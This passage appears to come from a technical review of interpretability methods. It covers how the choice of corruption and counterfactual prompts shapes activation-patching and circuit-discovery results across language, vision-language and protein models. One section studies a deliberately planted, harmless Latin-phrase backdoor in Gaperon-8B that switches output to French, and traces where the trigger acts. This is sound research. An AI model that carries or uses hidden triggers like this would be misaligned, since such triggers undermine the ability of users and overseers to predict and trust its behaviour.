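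Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. They prove that for nearly every shape, patching coordinates between enough pairs will eventually produce a point outside the shape. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, where every combination is natural.

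They also measured the problem in three other techniques that intervene on activations. One adds the average difference in activations between two classes. Another reconstructs activations from a learned set of features with a sparse autoencoder. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in an activation correspond to the variables of a hypothesized algorithm, then patches only those directions. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

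Leaving the natural distribution can be harmless. If later layers ignore a direction, a strange value along it changes nothing. If they use only the sign of a value, an unusually large positive number has the same effect as an ordinary one. Grant and colleagues call the set of changes that never affect the output the behavioral null-space. Formally, for a function $\psi$ that represents the rest of the network and a set $X$ of activations, it is

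$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

Divergence is misleading when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. One constructed example is a small network with three units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. To find out what makes the network output class A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the two natural activations of class B.

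| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works in both cases, since each score becomes positive. But in the first B case, the score comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would take the positive score as evidence for a mechanism the network never uses. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, unit 3 turned off and the score returned to zero.

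Testing an intervention in only one context can also miss a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value. When the context value is 0, the altered activation still gives class A. When it is 0.9, the same activation gives class C, although no natural activation would give class C at that value.

Whether the divergence matters depends on the claim. The claim "restoring these layers brings back the answer after noise" describes the experiment, so it remains true however strange the activations are. The claim "the model uses these layers to recall facts in ordinary text" holds only if the noised model works the same way as the undisturbed one. Noise makes this second claim riskier because the run is unnatural even before the patch.

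Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by training the alignment to keep patched activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a synthetic task, this lowered a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. Lower divergence also predicted better results on classes left out of training. The method reduces the risk of hidden pathways but can't rule them out. It applies to learned directions, not to ordinary patching of whole heads or layers. For interventions in general, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting the divergence and testing in several contexts.

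### Newer language models

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Gaperon-8B. The model's developers had planted a harmless backdoor during training, so that a nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. To find where in the model the switch happens, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the phrase's embeddings with either Gaussian noise or the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of". They ran both versions on the same 30 prompts, with five random draws for each.

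The two corruptions gave similar results late in the network. Restoring the residual stream at the last token in layer 7, 15 or 31, or restoring the last MLP, gave patching effects that differed by no more than about 3 percentage points between the two corruptions. But at layer 3, restoring the residual stream recovered 1 percent of the gap with noise and 47 percent with common words.

The size of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs can't account for this. The median logit difference between French and English was about 5.5 in the clean run, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with common words. The gap was smaller with noise (6.4 compared with 7.9), which would raise the percentages for noise. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that noise gives incoherent input to the heads in layers 4 to 7, which still read from the corrupted positions. By the later layers, the last token already holds everything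 needed to produce French, so restoring it works whatever is at the other positions.

Other results suggest that noise damaged the model. In 6 of 10 test cases, the noised model produced repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text instead of English. When Kulumba and colleagues instead patched from the corrupted run into the clean one, noise removed more than 100 percent of the French signal at every layer, while common words removed about 95 percent.

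They conclude that the structure of their circuit doesn't depend on the corruption. This is well supported for the late layers, but less convincing for their claim that the trigger signal builds up most steeply around layers 4 and 5, since with common words nearly half of the effect is already available at layer 3.

Corrupting a prompt with real words doesn't guarantee simple behavior either. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied how five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters recover from damaged prompts, such as those with some words replaced by function words. Garg and Beck moved the last token's activation step by step from its clean state to its corrupted state and compared the output with a linear prediction. The prediction was accurate a quarter of the way along, but at the full distance, its error in the last layer was six to eight times as large on prompts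 where the model failed as on prompts where it recovered.

Activation patching requires a corruption that removes the behavior, so experiments tend to use prompts of the kind that Garg and Beck count as failures, where the linear approximation is least reliable. Some of the problems that researchers attribute to noise may come from breaking the behavior, whether by noise or by a swapped word.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* selects important layers on one set of facts and checks them on another, which protects against choosing layers by chance. But both sets use the same noise, so the check would not catch an artifact of the noise.

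### Noise and swaps in images

Vision-language models convert an image into visual tokens that a language model processes with a question. An image has no obvious equivalent of a one-word swap, so researchers have often used noise. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still adds noise to all visual tokens in four model families, at the usual three standard deviations, which reduces accuracy to chance.

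Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced noise with pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass. In the vision-language models BLIP and LLaVA, these pairs produced large patching effects in early and middle MLP layers, whereas noise highlighted only the last layers. The pattern was nearly the same when they made the pairs by using an image generator to change one part of a picture, instead of using photographs.

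The two methods clearly disagree, but the argument for preferring the pairs is weaker. Golovanevsky and colleagues point out that results from the pairs match earlier work on the importance of middle layers, including that of Meng and colleagues. But Meng and colleagues got their result with noise, and swapping words instead nearly eliminated the middle-layer peak in GPT-2 XL. Golovanevsky and colleagues also write that Zhang and Nanda demonstrated that noise can lead to illusory results, but Zhang and Nanda presented this only as a possibility.

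Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) argue in *V-SEAM* that replacing a whole image may change the background as well as the property under study. They used a segmentation tool to outline the relevant region and edited only that region, for example by turning a red object green. They discarded about 10 percent of the edits because the change failed or spread beyond the region. With this method, they found that LLaVA and InstructBLIP processed objects mainly in layers 5 to 10, and attributes and relationships in layers 9 to 15.

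A swap can also fail to remove the property being tested. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) measured features (patterns of activation that track some property) in the model PaliGemma 2 while changing the image and keeping the text. Features related to reading text lost 16.6 percent of their activation when the original image was replaced with another from the same dataset, 28.7 percent with random pixels, and 36.8 percent with a blank gray image. The replacement image often contained text too, which could still activate the features. A smaller effect after a swap may therefore mean only that the two inputs share the property.

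Some conclusions stay the same under a different corruption even when the individual measurements change. *Where To Look?* (2026) compared blur with noise from a diffusion process in the image encoders of several models. With both methods, the correlation between causal importance and spatial location was close to zero for most models. For LLaVA-NeXT, however, it changed from 0.042 with noise to −0.022 with blur. Neither method produces a normal alternative image, so this test can't show whether swapping in such an image would give the same result.

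Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found a case in which the choice of corruption changes the conclusion about how visual information reaches the last token in Qwen3-VL. The information can come directly from the image tokens or pass through the question tokens first. To test which route the model uses, they took two images with different answers and replaced the question tokens' activations in one run with those from the other, so that the image tokens supported one answer and the question tokens supported the other.

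When the task was to name an object, the model followed the image tokens in 100 percent of cases with synthetic images and 97 percent with natural ones. This indicates that it normally uses the direct route. When the task was to locate one object relative to another, it followed the question tokens in 98 percent of cases with synthetic images and 91 percent with natural ones.

But when Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route or patched with corrupted inputs, the model could also name objects through the question tokens. The model uses this pathway for spatial relations, but doesn't normally use it to name objects. The results probably differ because a swapped image supplies a competing answer, while a corrupted image does not. When two answers compete, the output shows which route the model relies on, but when only one is available, any route that can carry it looks sufficient.

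## Changing different parts of the same prompt

Swapping words keeps the corrupted prompt normal, but most prompts contain several words that a researcher could swap. Zhang and Nanda tried two options in the indirect object task. One changes the second "John" to "Mary". The other leaves the second "John" alone and replaces the first two names with random ones:

- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to"
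- Second "John" changed: "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to"
- First two names changed: "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to"

They denoised every head of GPT-2 small on 500 sentences with each corruption. With logit difference as the metric, the two corruptions identified different parts of the circuit:

| Class | Main heads | Detected with second "John" changed | Detected with first two names changed |
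|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0 | none | none |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | 5.5 | none |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Of the nine heads detected in total, only three appear in both columns. The choice of which words to corrupt made more difference here than the choice between swapping them and adding noise. The two methods detected the same heads when applied to the first two names, and differed by only one head when applied to the second "John".

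### Restoring a position or restoring a name

Zhang and Nanda suggest that changing the second "John" traces the indirect object's name or its position, while changing the first two names shows where the model processes the names themselves. We can infer a more detailed explanation from the published circuit, but they did not test it.

Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the first two names, and let $p$ be the position that the name movers copy from. In this simplified circuit, the output is $n_p$. On the clean prompt, the names are John and Mary and $p = 2$, so the output is "Mary".

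Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes $p = 1$ and the output "John", but leaves both names in the prompt. Restoring $p$ is enough to bring back the output "Mary", because that name is still in the prompt to copy.

Changing the first two names removes "Mary" from the sentence. Restoring $p = 2$ now produces "Bob". The output is "Mary" only if we restore a component that has already copied that name.

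In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads supply position information, and the name movers output the name. Restoring an S-inhibition head after the first corruption shifts the attention of all three name movers back toward "Mary". Restoring one name mover changes only that head's own output, while the other two still favor "John". This probably explains why name movers 9.6 and 10.0 fell below the cutoff of two standard deviations even though both contribute. The large effects of the S-inhibition heads also raise the cutoff by increasing the standard deviation.

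After the second corruption, restoring an S-inhibition head brings back the signal to avoid both "John" and the position of the first name. At best, this makes the name movers copy "Bob". It might also raise the logit difference slightly by lowering the logit of "John", which still appears in the second half of the sentence, but no S-inhibition head had a detectable effect. A name mover's saved output already favors "Mary", so restoring it raises the "Mary" logit directly. Restoring a negative name mover's output lowers that logit directly.

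Patching can miss a component, such as a previous token head, for two different reasons. Changing the second "John" doesn't affect these heads because that word comes too late in the sentence. Changing the first two names alters their output, and restoring that output brings back the information that "and" follows "John". But this information only helps later heads avoid the first name in the sentence, and the changed sentence still doesn't contain "Mary".

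If this explanation is right, patching the S-inhibition heads should have an effect again under noising, which starts from a sentence that does contain "Mary". Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements with three new names fit this. Patching S-inhibition head 8.6 had almost no effect under denoising but a large one under noising. Their corruption also changed the second "John", so the comparison is close but not exact.

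The choice of metric also affects which heads are detected. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names and measured probability instead of logit difference, they detected only head 9.9, probably because "Mary" has almost no probability before patching. With all three names replaced, its probability was 0.0005. If the denoising effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured came entirely from the logit of "Mary", head 9.9 would raise a probability of 0.0005 to about 0.0066, and head 9.6 would raise it to about 0.0015. Head 9.9 has about 2.4 times the effect of head 9.6 in logits but about 6 times the effect in probability, so the weaker head is easier to miss when measuring probability.

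Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different words where the task allows it. Combining the two corruptions identifies nine heads, including all the name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. It still misses S-inhibition head 7.3, induction head 6.9, and all the duplicate token and previous token heads.

### Separating position from identity

The same distinction comes up in research on entity binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things in a text belong together. If a prompt lists several people and what each one has, a question about one person requires the model to find the matching object. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) considers three ways a model could do this:

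- A positional mechanism finds the object by its place in the list.
- A lexical mechanism finds it through the name it is paired with.
- A reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the object itself.

In an invented example, the original prompt is "Ann has the key, Ben has the map, Cara has the coin and Dan has the ring. What does Dan have?" The simplest counterfactual keeps the list and asks about Ann. Suppose a researcher copies the activation that controls the lookup from the counterfactual run into the original run, and the answer changes from "ring" to "key". The activation could encode "first in the list", "paired with Ann" or "the key". All three would produce the same answer, so even a patching effect of 100 percent wouldn't show which mechanism the model uses.

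*Mixing Mechanisms* solves this by designing pairs in which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In the invented example, the counterfactual could be "Ben has the key, Ann has the coin, Cara has the ring and Dan has the map. What does Ann have?" The answer to this prompt is "coin". Patching the lookup into the original prompt would then give one of these results:

| What the activation contains | Where it leads in the original prompt | Answer after the patch |
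|---|---|---|
| Second position | Ben's object | map |
| The name "Ann" | Ann's object | key |
| A pointer to the coin | The coin | coin |
| Nothing used for the lookup | Dan's object, as before | ring |

In this kind of patch, called an interchange intervention, the researcher works out in advance what each hypothesized algorithm would output, then compares the model's answer with those predictions. The original and counterfactual prompts contain the same names and objects and differ only in how these are ordered and paired.

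The results in *Mixing Mechanisms* show signs of more than one mechanism. The lexical and reflexive signals each peak sharply at a single item. The positional signal is broader, so the model's answers after a patch cluster around the position that signal indicates and become less common farther from it.

This spread makes short lists hard to interpret. In the invented example, the positional mechanism favors the second item, the map. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms predict the items on either side of it, the key and the coin. If the model sometimes answers "key", the cause could be the lexical mechanism or an imprecise positional one. A longer list, with the three predicted answers far apart, would make it easier to separate the broad positional signal from the narrow lexical and reflexive ones.

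Another possible explanation for the answer "coin" is that the model had already finished the lookup by the time of the patch, so the activation contained the retrieved word instead of a pointer to it. Removing the coin from the original prompt would separate these possibilities, for the same reason that removing "Mary" separated the name movers from the S-inhibition heads. A pointer would then have nothing to point to, but the model could still output a word it had already retrieved. *Mixing Mechanisms* tests the reflexive mechanism in a further experiment before concluding that it exists.

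### Moving the label or moving the answer

Multiple-choice questions also combine two kinds of information, because a model has to find the right option and then output its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B do this. They used elementary and middle-school science questions and simple prompts such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" followed by four options.

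Wong and colleagues made two kinds of counterfactual. Suppose the original options are "(A) white" followed by "(B) grey", and white is correct. Swapping the symbols gives "(B) white" followed by "(A) grey", while swapping the content gives "(A) grey" followed by "(B) white". Both swaps change the right answer from A to B, but "white" stays first in the list only when the symbols are swapped.

They patched the residual stream at the line break after each option. In one version they replaced the whole state, and in the other only the part along a single direction. They had found this direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the state whether an option was correct.

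There were also two ways to match the options between prompts. Matching by content copies the state after "white" to the position after "white" in the other prompt. Matching by symbol copies the state for option A to the position after the other prompt's option A, whatever its content. The patching effects below are based on the logit of the clean answer alone:

| Model | What was swapped | Matched by | Correctness direction | Whole state |
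|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Symbol | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Symbol | Symbol | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Content | Content | −0.28 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Content | Symbol | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Symbol | Content | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Symbol | Symbol | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | Content | Content | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | Content | Symbol | 0.38 | 0.91 |

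Patching the correctness direction worked only when the options were matched by symbol. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction is tied to the symbol, but there is a simpler explanation. "White" is correct in both prompts, so the value along this direction should be about the same after "white" in both, and copying it would change almost nothing. Matching by symbol instead copies the value for a correct option onto an incorrect one, and vice versa, which would change the answer even if the direction tracked only correctness. Only the −0.28 for Llama doesn't fit this explanation, since copying an unchanged value should have no effect.

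Patching the whole state in Llama gave different results depending on the counterfactual. When the options were matched by symbol, the patch restored 94 percent of the gap with swapped symbols but only 18 percent with swapped content. A researcher who tried only one counterfactual would conclude that the state can move freely between options with the same label if they swapped symbols, and that it can't if they swapped content.

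Wong and colleagues suggest that the figure is low because the patched state, saved after "white", now follows "grey" and so doesn't match its surroundings. However, the same mismatch occurs when the symbols are swapped, so it can't explain the difference on its own. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was instead larger with swapped content.

Wong and colleagues propose that the models first select the winning option by its content, soon after the last option, and later convert that choice into a letter. Much of the evidence comes from a second probe, which predicts which of the four options is correct. Wong and colleagues trained it on prompts with the letters in their usual order, then tested it on prompts with the letters shuffled. At the end of the options, the probe could still identify the position of the winning content but not its new letter, while close to the answer the reverse was true.

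They then patched only the part of the state that this probe uses. With both counterfactuals, the effect was negligible at the end of the options and at the word "Answer". It rose sharply to above 1 at the opening parenthesis just before the answer letter, which means that the clean answer's logit was higher in the patched run than in the clean run.

Swapping the content tests the first stage better than swapping the symbols. Swapping the symbols leaves the winning content in the same position, so the early patch may have replaced a value with an identical one. Swapping the content moves the winning content from first to second. If the later stage relied on the early signal, restoring "first option" should then have pushed the answer back to A, but the effect was also negligible.

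The patches therefore support the second stage better than the first. The probe shows that information about the winner is present at the end of the options, but not that the model uses it from there. Replacing the whole state after individual options changed the answer, so the later stage may read from those positions instead. Wong and colleagues did not identify which attention heads carry out either stage, and they tested only two fairly small models with one prompt format.

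### Four ways to break a repeated protein segment

Different counterfactuals sometimes lead to the same mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) studied ESM-3, a protein language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Proteins are chains of amino acids, written as letters, and many contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy and had the model predict it, which it can do by finding the corresponding place in the other copy.

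To break the repeat, they corrupted the other copy and left the one with the hidden amino acid alone. They compared four main methods, shown here on a segment from their paper:

| Method | Corrupted segment |
|---|---|
| None (original) | KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG |
| Similar amino acids | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA |
| Dissimilar amino acids, half the segment | KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI |
| Permutation | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG |
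| Masking | Every amino acid hidden |

The similar and dissimilar replacements come from BLOSUM62, a matrix that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. Permutation keeps the same amino acids but changes their order. ESM-3 was trained to predict masked amino acids, so masking is less unusual for it than Gaussian noise is for GPT-2.

All four methods made the model much worse at predicting the hidden amino acid. As a control, Pomerants and colleagues corrupted a segment at the same distance on the other side, which had a much smaller effect. Replacing half of the original segment with dissimilar amino acids was nearly as damaging as replacing all of it, while corrupting 20 percent had less effect.

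To find a circuit with each method, they then ranked the model's attention heads and MLP layers using a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. Starting with the highest-ranked components, they enlarged the circuit until it reached 85 percent faithfulness, with everything outside it set to its value on the corrupted sequence.

With similar amino acids, the circuit for inexact repeats contained an average of 46 MLP layers and 158 of the model's 1,152 attention heads, or about 17 percent of its components. The circuits for exact repeats contained about 14 percent. The other three methods needed larger circuits to reach the same faithfulness on inexact repeats, but on exact repeats, dissimilar amino acids gave circuits about as large as similar ones did.

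The smaller circuits were largely contained in the larger ones. Permutation recovered 83.3 percent of the neurons found with similar amino acids, including 73.5 percent of those that Pomerants and colleagues had linked to biological properties. Circuits found with one method had comparable faithfulness when tested with the others. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects how compact the circuit is more than which mechanism it reveals.

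The difference in size may come from how faithfulness is measured. Replacing amino acids with similar ones preserves some biochemical information, so components outside the circuit still carry part of what the model needs, and the circuit can be smaller. But if the smaller circuit relied heavily on that outside information, it should do much worse when masking removes it. Faithfulness is comparable across methods, which is good evidence that the smaller circuit contains most of the mechanism.

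The overlap between components is weaker evidence because the circuits are large. The circuit for inexact repeats includes most of the model's MLP layers, and they make up more than a fifth of the circuit. Any two circuits that include most of the MLP layers will share many components, whatever the counterfactual. This doesn't apply to the attention heads, since the circuit includes only about 14 percent of them.

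Some of the disagreement between counterfactuals in the neuron results appears to come from sampling. When Pomerants and colleagues repeated the search on five random samples of proteins with the same counterfactual, 9,461 different neurons appeared in at least one circuit, but only 3,394 appeared in four or more. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 83.3 percent.

The protein result is also narrower than the comparison in GPT-2 small, which changed different sets of names. All four protein methods corrupt the same segment and break the same match between the two copies, so comparing them resembles comparing noise with a swap for the second "John". Those two gave similar lists of heads under logit difference.

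A closer equivalent would change only the amino acid that the model has to copy, which in the example is the V in "KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG". The two copies would still line up, so components that locate the matching position should behave similarly in both runs and have little effect when patched. Components that carry the copied amino acid would still change. Comparing the resulting circuit with the one from permutation would test whether the mechanism looks the same when the counterfactual changes what the model copies instead of where it finds it.

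## Changing the sentence template or the vocabulary

A researcher can also study the same behavior with a different sentence template, or keep the template and use rarer words. These changes matter most for automated methods, which build one circuit by averaging over hundreds of prompt pairs, so the mix of prompts affects which components the circuit includes.

### How automated methods build a circuit

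Automated methods usually test connections instead of whole components. A connection, or edge, carries one component's output through the residual stream to a later component. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

One method, ACDC, tests edges one after another. It replaces the signal along an edge with its value from the corrupted run, and permanently removes the edge if the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Another method, EAP-IG, is faster because it scores all edges together. It is attribution patching with the gradient averaged over several points between the clean and corrupted runs, like the method Pomerants and colleagues used on proteins.

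The researcher averages each edge's score over all the prompt pairs, keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages, and discards any that no longer connect to the rest. As with single heads, an edge scores zero on any pair where the corruption doesn't change the signal the edge carries.

The usual way to compare two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 100-edge circuits that share 50 edges score 50/150, or 0.33. Larger circuits also score higher by chance. Random circuits that each contain 5 percent of a model's edges would score about 0.03, while those with 31 percent would score about 0.18.

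### Rewording the prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes resampling variation, where a circuit changes because a researcher draws new prompts of the same kind, from rephrasing variation, where it changes because the prompts are worded differently.

To measure resampling variation, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits within each template. Part of the variation came from EAP-IG itself, which weights every gradient equally, however far the activation moves between points. When they weighted each gradient by that distance, the four circuits overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

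Even with better scoring, Wu and colleagues found that circuits varied when prompts were rephrased. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. Templates included "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]", and the corrupted prompt changed a noun from singular to plural or the reverse. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the indirect object and greater-than tasks.

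Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can list every possible template. They also compared the circuits for two prompts. "The senators like to watch television shows and" produced a circuit of 712 edges, and "The teachers the parent" produced one of 754. The Jaccard index was 0.126, which works out to 164 shared edges. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about 17, so the overlap is small but well above chance.

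They then ran each prompt with the other prompt's circuit. The scores below are the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones:

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the senators circuit reverses the intended effect on the teachers prompt, but it may only have failed to transfer. A circuit that did nothing would leave the output at its value in the corrupted run, which is probably also negative because the corrupted prompt calls for the other verb form. If that value is around −0.22, the senators circuit had no effect. In the opposite direction, the teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt despite the low overlap.

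The two prompts also differ in the position of the changed word. "Parent" is the last word of its prompt, so its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. "Senators" is near the start, so attention heads have to move its number to that position. Some of the difference between templates may come from the position of the corrupted word, as it did when Zhang and Nanda corrupted different names. Position can't explain the whole difference, because the teachers circuit didn't fail on the senators prompt.

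*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) also reports template-dependent circuits, as Wu and colleagues point out. Its method traces signals between heads in a single forward pass without a corrupted prompt, so the position of a corrupted word can't explain the result. On the indirect object task, the circuits for individual prompts fell into recurring "prompt families" that followed the template.

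Different templates don't always produce nearly separate circuits. Wu and colleagues tested small code-writing models, including sparse ones whose developers had set most of the weights to zero to make the circuits more compact. For closing a quotation in Python, the mean overlap between templates' circuits was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with similar performance. For a task involving the keywords "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both models. Greater sparsity increased the overlap between templates, but also between different tasks, so the increase may only mean that sparser models reuse the same parts for more purposes.

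### How many circuits a task has

To count circuits, researchers must decide how similar two of them have to be to be treated as the same circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) ranks all edges by importance and correlates the rankings, which avoids having to choose which edges to keep. The paper applies this method to addition in Gemma-2-2B, using 64 kinds of problem that differ in how many digits each number has.

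With a correlation cutoff of 0.4, all 64 kinds of problem belonged to one family. A cutoff of 0.6 gave about five families, and the number approached 64 as the cutoff approached 1. Problems with a longer first number separated from those with a longer second number, and the model's accuracy on the two sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points, so the groups weren't arbitrary. But the data don't show that five is the correct number of circuits.

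The size of a circuit's components also affects how consistent and task-specific the circuit is. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers were consistent within a task, but disabling one task's circuit reduced accuracy on another task about as much as disabling that other task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more task-specific but much less consistent. High overlap between the circuits for two templates is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism if unrelated tasks also need the shared components.

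### Changing only how common the words are

Circuits can differ even when the template stays fixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tested Pythia models on a copying task made of unrelated words. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target next. The corrupted prompt replaced the repeated words with random ones, which removed the cue to copy.

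They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. For a fifth condition, they sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The mean Jaccard index in the largest model was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. Two circuits of equal size with these indices would share about 56 and 54 percent of their edges. Drawing new words from the same band therefore changed almost half the circuit, and switching to a different band changed little more. Circuits for rarer words also tended to be larger. In the largest model, circuits contained 3.2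 percent of all edges for the rarest band and 2.5 percent for the most common.

Such differences may arise because the model processes rare and common words by different mechanisms. The model may instead have several interchangeable routes for the same computation, with ACDC keeping a slightly different selection each time. If either of two edges is enough, removing one makes the other necessary, so a small change in the prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps. Measuring the overlap between circuits can't distinguish these explanations, because the circuits would have different edges in both cases.

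### Testing a circuit on another condition's prompts

The cross-condition transfer test compares what circuits do instead of which edges they contain. A researcher finds one circuit with prompts from condition $i$ and another with prompts from condition $j$, then evaluates both on condition $j$. The shortfall of the borrowed circuit is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the circuits, $D_j$ is a set of test prompts from condition $j$, and $f$ measures faithfulness or accuracy. Interchangeable circuits should have a shortfall near zero even if they share few edges. If the conditions use different mechanisms, the borrowed circuit should lack edges that it needs, and the shortfall should be large. The protein circuits that Pomerants and colleagues tested with other counterfactuals passed a version of this test.

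Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits were on average only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the other conditions. They also built a shared core from the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In models above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between a full circuit and the smaller set of edges common to all five. That smaller set was often inadequate alone, and in the largest model it achieved only 14 percent of a full circuit's accuracy.

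A replication on subject-verb agreement, which used one sentence pattern and nouns of different frequencies, gave similar results. A circuit's advantage on its own frequency band was between 0.2 and 1.9 points, and was statistically significant in only one of the five models.

The averages combine two directions of transfer that gave different results. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1 percent accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached 71.7 percent on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Results on the agreement task support this explanation, because the rare-word circuits there weren't consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Still, a circuit found with common words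 can miss edges that the model needs for rare ones.

Their results on "band-specific" edges, which they define as edges found in only one of the five conditions, are less informative than they look. They report that adding these edges to the ones common to all five conditions improves accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on the edges' own band. But the improvement is as large as the whole accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuit, and in a separate test, edges found in only one condition added almost nothing. The added sets probably include edges that several conditions share, which would help on all of those conditions.

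They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output then followed the source prompt at least 94 percent of the time. They used the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and close to it in the others. The state there should already contain the answer, so the swap would succeed even if the model had found the answer differently for each band.

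### Whether the test can detect a real difference

To check that a transfer test can fail, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and use a table it had memorized. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, while disabling MLP layers damaged recall but not copying.

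They then ran the same procedure on those six models. Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This shows that the procedure can detect mechanisms that use largely separate components. It is weaker evidence that the procedure can detect mechanisms that share most of their components, which are more likely in a pretrained model. The copying experiment also had an 80 percent chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge for all word positions at once, so the test could also miss bands that use the same edge at different positions.

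### How the evaluation affects the score

Transfer results depend on whether the evaluation keeps individual edges or whole components. An edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while a component-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. For example, if a circuit includes only the connection from head A to head B, a component-level evaluation also passes head A's clean output to every other later component.

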